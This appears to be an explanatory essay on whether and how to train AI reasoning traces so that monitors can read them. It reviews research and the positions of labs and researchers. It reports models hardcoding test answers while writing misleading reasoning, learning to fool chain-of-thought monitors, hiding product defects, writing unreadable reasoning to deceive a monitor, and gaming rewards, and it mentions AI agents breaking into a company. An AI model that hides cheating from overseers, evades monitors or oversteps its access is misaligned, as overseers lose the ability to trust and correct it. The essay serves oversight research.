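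The post calls on all frontier companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task the models can do without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. With figures from several companies, outsiders could estimate how much unwritten reasoning to expect from a model with Astra's perplexity. Anything well above that estimate would point to another cause, such as looping, contamination or OpenAI's later training of the model.

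## Training reasoning to reveal more

Some researchers supervise the chain of thought to make it reveal more, either by rewarding a model for informative reasoning or by training it on examples that openly discuss what influenced an answer. Mowshowitz's rule, read literally, forbids these methods too. But they reward a model for disclosing a shortcut, so the usual argument that it will learn to hide one doesn't apply directly.

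### Where outcome training stops helping

RL that grades only outcomes can make a model's reasoning reveal more for a while. In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They put hints into multiple-choice questions and counted how often the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the model's answer. Early in training, this rate rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to its starting level, then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

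The same researchers also rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, even though nobody had penalised them for mentioning it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) likewise finds that standard RL can raise a model's reward while its reasoning leaves out many of the shortcuts it takes.

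An obvious remedy is to reward the model whenever a monitor that reads its reasoning reaches the right verdict. Matt MacDermott and colleagues tried this in 2025, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes the gains as limited and inconsistent, possibly because a yes-or-no signal gives the model little information about what to change. If the monitor misses a three-entry table, the attempt gets a low score, but the score doesn't indicate that one sentence about the three test values would have been enough. The model has to write that sentence by chance before RL can reinforce it.

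*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with the same kind of reward, which it used as a benchmark for its own method. The reward kept a monitor accurate on coding and mathematics tasks. However, the developer has to know which attempts cheat, and could then simply stop rewarding them. The reward is most useful if a model that learns to be candid on tasks with known answers stays candid on tasks without them.

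### Teaching a model to admit its shortcuts

Fine-tuning can teach a model to acknowledge what influenced its answer, so that RL can reinforce those admissions. In 2025, Miles Turpin and colleagues trained a model on reasoning that they had edited to acknowledge cues pointing to a wrong answer. They then used RL to reward the model for following such cues. Afterwards, 6% of its responses were hacks that the reasoning didn't reveal, compared with 88% for a model without the earlier fine-tuning. The model still hacked, so the method mainly made the hacking visible. The model may have kept acknowledging the cues because outcome-only RL doesn't penalise admissions. Fu, Li and colleagues caution in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) that the tests mostly used cues similar to those in training.

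Counterfactual simulation training, by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, rewards a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis because a colleague suggested it, but its reasoning attributes the diagnosis to the patient's blood sugar. If the researchers removed the colleague's opinion from the question, the second model would wrongly predict the same diagnosis, and the reasoning would score badly. According to Fu and colleagues, the method has so far covered only questions with two possible answers.

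In December 2025, OpenAI introduced "confessions", a training method that rewards honesty without grading the chain of thought. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, OpenAI asked it for a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions and rules. A judge scored the report only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer.

In the Roman-numeral task, a model that passed the tests with a three-entry table would keep its full task reward and earn more for confessing, so it would have no incentive to deny the hack as long as the truth was easier to produce than a false story that the judge would accept. In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all the cases, so it depends partly on how often the model misbehaved and doesn't measure how much of the misbehaviour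 went unconfessed. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

A confession comes too late to block a harmful action, and a model can't confess a mistake it hasn't noticed. But because the judge doesn't grade the chain of thought, a developer can still compare it with the confession and investigate any contradiction.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Most of these methods require someone to decide what the model should disclose. Anwar and colleagues wanted a reward that didn't require this, since developers can't list every kind of misbehaviour in advance. They used mutual information, which here measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the model's output, beyond what the prompt reveals.

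To estimate it, the researchers compare several attempts at the same prompt. Suppose there are two, and the model gives the output of one attempt a probability of 0.9 after that attempt's own reasoning and 0.3 after the other's. The average is 0.6, so the reward is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If the two probabilities were swapped, the reward would be log(0.3/0.6), or about −0.69. If they were equal, it would be zero. In practice, they use groups of eight or more attempts and divide the result by the length of the output.

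Suppose that in one attempt at the Roman numerals, the model explains the subtraction rule but submits the three-entry table, while in another it says it will return three stored values and submits the same table. The table is more probable after the candid reasoning, so the candid attempt scores above zero and the misleading one below, without anyone having to label the table as cheating. But if the model explains the subtraction rule and submits the table in every attempt, the table is about equally probable after each explanation, so all the scores are close to zero. The reward can strengthen the connection between reasoning and output only if that connection already varies between attempts.

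The researchers first added this reward to ordinary RL on three tasks with loopholes. In a coding task, the grader ran two visible tests and left out a third. In a mathematics task, it accepted any negative number as correct. In a task that involved translating theorems into the formal language Lean, it accepted anything that compiled, including statements with no real content.

When models were trained with only the task reward, monitoring got much worse on the mathematics and Lean tasks. Even without training against a monitor, the models wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then used the loophole. Adding a penalty from a monitor made the problem worse. On the coding task, hacking fell for about 400 steps, then returned once the model had learned to fool the monitor.

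When the researchers kept the monitor's penalty and added the mutual-information reward, hacking disappeared from the coding task, never took hold in the mathematics task and became less common in the Lean task. In the earlier toy calculation, concealed hacking earned 0.80 at L = 1 and honest work earned 0.38. An extra reward for reasoning that matches the output would have to favour honest work by more than 0.42 for honest work to earn more than concealed hacking.

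A judge also rated the reasoning's legibility and coverage (completeness) from 0 to 4. With the new reward, coverage rose from 1.7 to 2.6 on the coding task and from 1.0 to 2.5 on the Lean task. Legibility stayed near 4 under every reward, even when the reasoning was misleading, so a developer who checked only legibility would have missed the problem.

### Discouraging private codes

The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so it can go up even if nobody else understands the reasoning. A model could learn to use "I will apply the subtraction rule" to mean "I will submit the table". The phrase would then predict the table very well but mislead a monitor into thinking the model would apply the rule.

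To discourage this, *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a constraint. It takes a chain of thought, compares what the trained model and the starting model would output after it, and limits the difference. Suppose the starting model submits the table 1% of the time after explaining the subtraction rule, and the trained model does so 50% of the time. If the only alternative is a general function, the chi-squared divergence, the measure of difference that the method uses, is

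0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1 ≈ 24.

The researchers set limits between 0.2 and 1, which regular use of this code would far exceed. If the limit applies to the average over many attempts, though, a code that appears in one attempt in a hundred adds only about 0.24 to that average. The constraint also preserves whatever meanings the starting model already has. If that model often explains the subtraction rule and then submits the table, the constraint does nothing to stop it from pairing the two.

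This version of the method is a separate training stage that uses no task rewards, labels or monitor. The researchers cap the highest scores within each group of attempts so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. They apply the mutual-information reward only to the reasoning tokens and the constraint only to the output tokens.

### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

The constraint allows a model to use different reasoning, so training can improve monitorability in two ways. In revelation, the model continues to hack, but its reasoning reveals the hack. In replacement, it switches to other reasoning that leads to different behaviour, such as an honest explanation followed by an honest program. Both can earn a high reward because the reasoning predicts the output in each case. Which one happens depends on what the starting model can already do, since a model that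 can't solve the task honestly has no honest solution to switch to.

The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to pass visible coding tests while fooling a monitor. They also tried rewarding longer reasoning, which is usually easier to monitor, to check whether length alone explained any improvement.

| | Before | Mutual information with constraint | Mutual information without constraint | Reward for length |
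|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% | 64.4% |
| Fully correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% | 26.5% |
| Hacks the monitor catches (recall) | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% | 3.9% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 3.0% |
| Average length of reasoning, in tokens | 53 | 237 | 359 | 233 |

With the constraint, hacks that escaped the monitor fell from about 85 to about 17 per 100 attempts, mostly because hacking became less common. The monitor improved greatly but still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. Its g-mean² score was about 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. The length reward produced reasoning of nearly the same length but almost no gain in recall.

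To see how the behaviour had changed, the researchers had the original model write code from the retrained model's reasoning. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. The retrained model, using the same reasoning as in the first case, solved 48.2%. The original model could therefore already write correct programs when the reasoning led to them, and the change was a case of replacement, in which training made such reasoning more common.

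The reasoning also revealed more about some of the remaining hacks. In one problem, the original model stated the correct formula for tetrahedral numbers, then wrote code that returned stored answers for 5 and 6, the inputs in the visible tests. After training, the reasoning described checking for those two inputs and stated that the code would return nothing for others, and the monitor flagged it. But on a problem that asked for the smallest number in a list, the reasoning sometimes still described a general method before the model wrote code that recognised only the test lists. The monitor missed all six hacks on that problem.

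The method worked better on the customer-support model that had learned from invented documents to hide product defects and disguise its reasoning. Where a defect existed, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of answers, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% of these answers to less than 2%. Without the constraint, denials disappeared, so the constraint that had protected working code in the coding test probably helped to preserve denials here.

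After GPT-OSS-120B had been trained to shorten its reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME. A simple reward for length did slightly better on all three tests, but with longer reasoning. Much of the benefit in this case may have come from letting the model write more again.

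Training also improved monitoring of models that nobody had deliberately made hard to monitor. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe responses rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, although the reasoning became shorter. Before training, the model often wrote a plan to comply and then gave a safe answer. Among partial chains of thought that led to safe answers, the share containing such a plan fell from 69% to 24%, so the monitor saw fewer misleading plans. Unsafe responses became less common on HarmBench but not on SORRY-Bench, a similar test. The method rewards predictable behaviour whether or not it is good, so a developer would need to check how behaviour had changed.

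### Teaching models to explain an influence

Fu and colleagues took a more direct approach, training three models to explain how an added influence affected their decisions. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in that influence, such as a suggested answer, a relevant fact, a reason to underperform or an incentive to deceive. They used three training methods.

- **SFT:** A copy of the model received private instructions to explain how it had used or rejected the influence. The researchers screened its responses and trained the model to produce them without those instructions.
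- **RL:** One judge read the answer to see whether it followed the influence. Another read only the reasoning to see whether the model said it was doing so. The reward depended on both verdicts.
- **Distillation:** The model wrote its own responses, and a frozen copy with private instructions rated each token. Training moved the model's reasoning towards the tokens that the copy considered more likely.

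The researchers measured monitorability on 12 tasks using three monitors, none of which was the judge used in RL. They also refined OpenAI's measure, which can overstate how many influenced answers a monitor detects. In the earlier example, a hint accounted for about 15 of the 18 runs in which the model gave the hinted answer. If the monitor flags 75% of the 18, that is 13.5 runs on average. At best, all of these are among the 15 caused by the hint, and recall is 90%, which is the figure OpenAI's measure gives. At worst, three are among the other runs, and recall is 70%.

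Average scores based on the upper figure rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and those based on the lower figure rose in 26. Gains based on the upper figure ranged from 0.01 to 30.5 points out of 100. The largest came when RL raised Mistral Small's score from 45.8 to 76.3. The methods used different amounts of training and tuning, so the results don't show which is best. Scores on some individual tasks fell substantially.

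The gains carried over to monitors not used in training, which is encouraging. But the researchers didn't test whether the models' reasoning stayed revealing when the models were instructed to hide an influence or evade a monitor.

The RL reward also has a serious side effect. It gives 4 points if the answer follows the influence and the reasoning discloses this, subtracts 2 if only one of these is true, and gives zero if neither is. So when the influence is a request to underperform or a reason to deceive, a model earns more by misbehaving openly than by refusing.

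One example involved marketing an app that secretly collected users' data. The original Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it had to refuse the deception, then recommended advertising the app's privacy anyway. After training with each of the three methods, the model still recommended this, but its reasoning connected the recommendation to the pressure for downloads. Monitors could now easily recognise the influence of that pressure, but the recommendation was just as deceptive. To encourage candour without encouraging misbehaviour, a developer could give an honest refusal at least as many points as an admitted deception.

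### Whether leaving out the monitor escapes Goodhart's law

*Monitorability Is Trainable* argues that its method doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade. This is an advantage over penalising flagged reasoning, because a model can't learn a monitor's mistakes from a reward that doesn't use the monitor, and the reward gives it no reason to replace an admission with an innocent explanation.

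But training can still exploit the measure this method uses. The method rewards reasoning that lets the model itself predict the output, while a developer wants reasoning that reveals misbehaviour to someone else. Reasoning can achieve the first without the second in several ways.

The reasoning may predict the wrong things. Anwar and colleagues show that the information a chain of thought gives about an output has two parts:

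information about the output = information about the property of interest + information about everything else.

Whether a program is a hack is a yes-or-no question, so the answer can be worth at most log 2, or about 0.69, in reward. A long program also has variable names, comments and many other details to predict, and reasoning that includes them could raise the reward without mentioning the hack. The researchers prove that no property gets harder to monitor if training only adds information to the reasoning, but training isn't guaranteed to only add information.

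A model could also copy its answer into its reasoning. In the main tests, removing such copies lowered the coding monitor's recall only from 37.4% to 35.6%. In a separate test, 3.8% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought contained at least two copies of the answer when the model wasn't told how it was being graded. The share was 55.1% when the researchers told it that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and 26.0% when they described the reward in detail and explained how to exploit it. They found no meaningful difference in the reward between prompts, though their own estimate was 26% higher with the simpler explanation than with none. Copying an answer doesn't conceal anything, but it shows that a model can change its reasoning to suit this reward once it knows about it.

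The most worrying result came from an experiment that used the mutual-information reward without the constraint. The researchers also rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would get the answer wrong. Without the mutual-information reward, the model skipped steps in its reasoning. With it, results varied across five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it tended to fool the monitor with fewer omissions, sometimes by writing mistakes that it ignored in its answer. In the fifth, which had by far the highest mutual-information score, it wrote unreadable reasoning that the monitor almost always rejected.

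That model also became very bad at solving equations, and the researchers had changed the monitor's instructions for that run so that skipping steps no longer worked well. One small model under deliberate pressure to deceive is weak evidence about ordinary training. Still, as the researchers acknowledge, the result shows that the reward can discourage omissions without discouraging codes. If other parts of training reward concealment, preventing one way of hiding reasoning could push a model towards another.

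The later constraint should make new codes harder to learn, but *Monitorability Is Trainable* says this isn't guaranteed. In a test on GPQA questions that adjusted for length, the method didn't make a compressed model noticeably better at following instructions about its reasoning. The researchers still don't know whether the gains would survive further training or a determined attempt to evade monitoring, especially as models get better at working without written reasoning. The method would also need more compute for agents that take many steps, because it has to sample and score alternative continuations.

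Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities. A private code would then get little reward, because the other model couldn't use it to predict the output. But training would again involve an outside reader, and the model being trained could learn to fit that reader's predictions, including its mistakes.

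## Where researchers and developers draw the line

Rewarding a model for revealing more breaks Mowshowitz's rule but serves the rule's purpose of keeping the reasoning useful to a monitor. Researchers who share that purpose still disagree about which kinds of training to avoid. The evidence hasn't settled the disagreement, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier findings on whether RL harms monitorability as inconsistent.

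### Training on outputs alone

Mowshowitz would let developers read the reasoning and act on what they find, but train only on outputs. His position assumes that almost any training on the reasoning will eventually teach the model to hide its thinking, and that the harm from losing this warning sign would outweigh the benefits of the training. Kokotajlo values candid reasoning mainly for research, because it lets developers study how a training environment and a written specification shape what a model thinks.

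Nobody could follow the rule strictly, because Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects "this or any other LLM in any way" as pressure on the reasoning. A developer who repairs a broken test after reading about it in a chain of thought has therefore applied a little pressure. In the same post, Mowshowitz calls these bits of pressure precious and advises developers to use them wisely, so in practice his rule forbids routine training on the reasoning and limits other uses of the findings.

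The rule also costs money, since developers must pay for long chains of thought they might otherwise shorten. Mowshowitz thinks a company should pay willingly, because for most important tasks a 10% gain in reliability would be worth several times the price. But some of the benefit goes to everyone else, so companies will tend to spend too little. Kokotajlo expects most of them to give up readable reasoning once another method performs better, unless they agree not to.

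### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI lets imitation shape the reasoning before RL, then tries to keep the reasoning from the graders. In 2025 it recommended against applying "strong optimization pressure" directly to the reasoning of frontier models, and hoped that researchers would find a safe way to do so. Mowshowitz reprints this recommendation, which is narrower than his own rule. OpenAI's practice makes sense if concealment comes mainly from rewards that depend on the reasoning, and if imitation and spillover from graded answers do much less damage.

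Anthropic has a similar policy. The safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish said in 2025 that the company had adopted it, and Anthropic later restated it in Claude Opus 4.5's system card. The company has since reported several accidental breaches. System cards are probably the best place to look for its policy on reasoning, because its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is meant to publish some of its highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment when Cheng checked it in autumn 2026.

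Google's position is less clear. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides the figures showing that direct pressure made reward hacks more likely to go unmentioned. The report compares that run with one in which Google removed access to the thoughts, which suggests that Google considers hiding them safer. Publishing the measurement gives outsiders more information than a promise alone would, but it doesn't commit Google to anything. Several Google DeepMind researchers also signed the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, though only as individuals.

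Redwood Research warns company staff and outside activists against focusing too much on direct grading. It thinks habits inherited from older models, or spillover from graded answers, could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading that OpenAI disclosed. One reader of its review adds that imitation might teach a model that reasoning should look nice, even if the examples came from a candid model. The reader doubts this matters much if the imitation comes before RL. If it does matter, OpenAI's exception for imitation is less safe than it looks.

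The case for keeping graders away from the chain of thought still holds despite Redwood's warning. But the warning means that a developer can't assume reasoning is candid just because no grader read it, and also has to measure monitorability.

### Trading monitorability for alignment

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider monitorability, among other factors, when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, developers might return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the model. If a new architecture makes the reasoning unreadable, they should consider whether to go ahead with it and, if they release the model, explain the decision in the system card. Developers might also accept slightly lower monitorability in return for much better alignment, so Korbak and colleagues are wary of unconditional promises to protect chains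 of thought.

To trade some monitorability for better alignment, a developer has to measure both the loss and the gain, and reasoning that the training has shaped is poor evidence that alignment has improved.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post from August 2026, does not rule out any measure of alignment as a training target in advance, but recommends that developers reserve for validation other measures that are uncorrelated with the ones they train on. Two measures can be correlated because they degrade together or because they miss the same misbehaviour, and neither is easy to check.

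The post accepts some training against probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, but not against chain-of-thought monitors. Its case is partly based on an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which ordinary RL taught models to hardcode answers to a visible test. General deception probes had been almost perfect at detecting this, but after training they scored between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe trained on the same kind of task scored 1.00, so the activations still contained the evidence. By contrast, if training moves a thought out of the chain of thought, no new monitor of the text can recover it.

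The trade is therefore most defensible for a developer with several other checks that work. OpenAI didn't have them in September 2026. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, then at OpenAI, said chain-of-thought monitoring had "no good substitute now". Pachocki and colleagues still describe monitorability as a core part of OpenAI's safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe.

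### Keeping one character throughout

A different argument for supervising the reasoning comes from character training, which tries to give a model stable values and personality. Claude's chains of thought tend to read as if the assistant itself were thinking, while OpenAI's often read like a detached planner working out what the assistant should say.

On the Roman-numeral task, one model might write, "I want this function to work for every numeral." Another might write, "The rules call for a general solution, so the assistant should provide one." Both write the same honest code and get the same reward. If RL strengthens whatever motive led to the answer, the first model becomes more inclined to help and the second gets better at predicting what its developer wants. A developer who believed this would want the first kind of reasoning every time, and might have to reward it or supply many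 examples of it.

The argument is speculative, and it is as much a prediction of what developers will be tempted to do as a case for doing it. It depends on the assumption that the motive a model writes down is the one it acts on. Claude's character does seem more robust than that of OpenAI's models, but that may be because Anthropic is better at character training. OpenAI staff reply that their models behave fairly consistently despite the detached planner.

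A grader that checks whether the reasoning fits a well-meaning assistant could undermine monitoring. It would give "I can just return those three values" a lower score for being out of character, and so reward a model for keeping a helpful tone while it cheated.

A gentler option is to train character on answers without any reasoning and see whether it spreads to the chain of thought. Developers could then read the chain of thought to check whether the training had worked. So far, this kind of spread has been very small in OpenAI's models. If the character spread fully, the reasoning would change about as much as if it had been graded directly, which would raise some of the same worries.

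### Training for monitorability

*Monitorability Is Trainable* would allow training on the reasoning if the training makes the reasoning more informative about the output. This assumes that text which helps the model predict its own output will also help someone else predict it, which may not hold if the reasoning contains private codes or copied answers.

OpenAI may be moving in this direction. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, lists training schemes that "encourage monitorability without incentivizing obfuscation" among the approaches the company is investigating. Asking Astra to be more open doesn't seem to be enough. A monitor caught more hacks when OpenAI prompted Astra to be more monitorable than when it prompted Astra to be less so, but prompting for more monitorability brought no improvement over Astra's normal behaviour.

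A developer who trains on a monitorability score can no longer treat that score as independent evidence. This could become a practical problem, because Guan and colleagues have published most of the datasets in OpenAI's suite. Anyone can now use them to compare models or to train one.

### Three hard examples

Developers might want to make displayed reasoning inoffensive, stop a model from reasoning in unreadable shorthand, or reward it for citing its specification. The table shows what each position seems to imply about pursuing each goal by scoring the reasoning during RL. The entries are inferences, since the positions' defenders haven't taken a stance on all three cases.

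| Position | Inoffensive reasoning | Penalty for shorthand | Reward for citing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on outputs alone | No | No | No |
| No grading during RL | No | No, but clear examples are fine | No, but examples that cite rules are fine |
| Trade against alignment | Probably not | Probably | Only with independent evidence of better behaviour |
| One character throughout | Yes, if it suits the character | Yes | Doubtful |
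| Train for monitorability | No | Yes, if it keeps the content | No |

#### Reasoning that users can see

Users like to see a model's reasoning, and there is a public-interest case for showing it. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objects that users usually get only a sanitized summary. It argues that developers who hide the rest are deciding whether outside auditors and people who depend on these systems can understand them.

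Korbak and colleagues see the appeal of showing users a model's raw chain of thought, since users could report problems they notice. But a company that shows it has legal and reputational reasons to make it look safe. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing it. They also say that showing it could affect training even if the graders used in training never see it. People who rate answers may be influenced by the reasoning shown beside them, and a reward model trained on their ratings can pass that preference on.

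The solution is to edit the reasoning users see and leave the original unchanged. Mowshowitz suggests having the model first decide, in a short hidden chain of thought, whether the full reasoning will be safe to show. Alternatively, a second model could show inoffensive reasoning unchanged and replace the rest with a warning and whatever it can safely disclose. Even people who hold the strictest position could accept either method, provided that monitors read the hidden text and nobody trains the model on users' reactions to the displayed version.

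Training the original chain of thought to be inoffensive is much worse, because when a user asks for help with a weapon, the offensive part of the reasoning may be what a monitor needs to read.

#### Unreadable shorthand

A penalty for shorthand is the easiest of the three to defend. Like DeepSeek's reward for consistent language, it gives a model little reason to hide misbehaviour if the grader checks only the form of the text.

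The penalty could still lead a model to drop an optional remark about cheating instead of writing it in plain English. The developer should count how many admissions remain, as well as measure how readable the text has become. It should also check that the grader gives an admission the same score as an equally clear harmless sentence, since a language model asked to judge clarity may give a lower score to a sentence that describes a bad plan.

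OpenAI's practice would rule out this penalty but allow a developer to fine-tune the model on clear examples before RL. Fine-tuning is safer if it works, but the model could lose the habit during long RL.

#### Citing the specification

Suppose a developer adds 0.2 to the reward whenever the reasoning cites a relevant rule. With the task scores used earlier, an honest attempt that cites a rule earns 0.6 instead of 0.4, and a hack that cites one earns 1.1 instead of 0.9, so cheating is as attractive as before. The model has no new reason to hide its cheating, but citations stop being evidence of honest work once every attempt includes one. If honest attempts and hacks were equally common, and 80% of honest attempts and 10% of hacks cited a rule before the change, an attempt with a citation had an 89% chance of being honest. Once every attempt cites a rule, that chance falls to 50%.

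If the developer instead gives the 0.2 only when the reasoning also appears to follow the rule, a hack scores 0.9 when the plan is visible in the reasoning. It scores 1.1 when the reasoning refers to the rule and the plan is hidden. This is close to rewarding the model for getting past a monitor.

Two of the more permissive positions also give reasons against rewarding a model for citing rules. A model that cites rules sounds more like the detached planner than like an assistant with values of its own. The reward for informative reasoning gives no credit for a citation that appears in every attempt, because such a citation doesn't help predict which output will follow. Training a model to imitate good examples, as in deliberative alignment, avoids these rewards, but it can't guarantee that the model will use the rules it recites.

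### What outsiders can check

Under most of these positions, the public has to trust a developer's account of its own training. Korbak and colleagues want companies to agree on standard monitorability tests, run them regularly and publish the results in system cards, along with the methods and their limitations. They add that accuracy alone doesn't show that a monitor will prevent harm, and that tests may need to include models or people trying to evade it.

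Late testing can miss a lot. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Government testers can fill some of the gaps. AISI now publishes trends across models, but it ran out of time to test Astra's monitorability as an agent before release. OpenAI also doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning turned off, so independent researchers can't easily check how much it can do without writing out its reasoning.

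Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, some of the monitorability reporting the paper requests becomes a regulatory filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

A developer can report how monitorable its models are without committing to a minimum. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit, without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization". *Astra is hard to monitor* welcomes this promise but calls it vague, and asks OpenAI to name the limit. A usable limit would have to specify the tests, the monitor, the rate of false alarms and what the company must do if a model fails. Otherwise a developer could pass by changing the monitor or by testing the model only on tasks that require long reasoning.

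A limit that binds only one company gives its rivals an advantage. Micah Carroll of OpenAI therefore wants developers to agree on shared bounds, and Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to help write an industry-wide technical standard. Pachocki would go further and make companies' voluntary safety policies widely mandated conditions for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. The essay that makes this case, summarised in *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, also calls for international coordination.

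The confusion over Astra's architecture shows why auditors might help. After a press report on its looped design, researchers argued on social media about whether OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, with almost no facts to go on. OpenAI's Dean Ball compared this to arguing about a listed company's finances without audited accounts. Ball wants legislation that would let independent experts examine such decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. Redwood Research presents its review of OpenAI's accidental grading as a trial of outside scrutiny. Redwood expects similar mistakes to become more likely as companies delegate more development work to AI systems.

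The legal argument concerns accountability after something has gone wrong. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of scrutability, meaning how well people can examine what it does and why. They point to a series of incidents in 2026, including a several-day break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the break-in, said the team had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and that reasoning hidden in activations would have greatly undermined the investigation.

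US state laws require developers to report safety incidents, but as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, they don't yet specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A company could apparently report an incident on time and still delete the reasoning that explained it. To judge how far to trust that reasoning, an investigator would need the original text and a record of any training applied to the model's reasoning.
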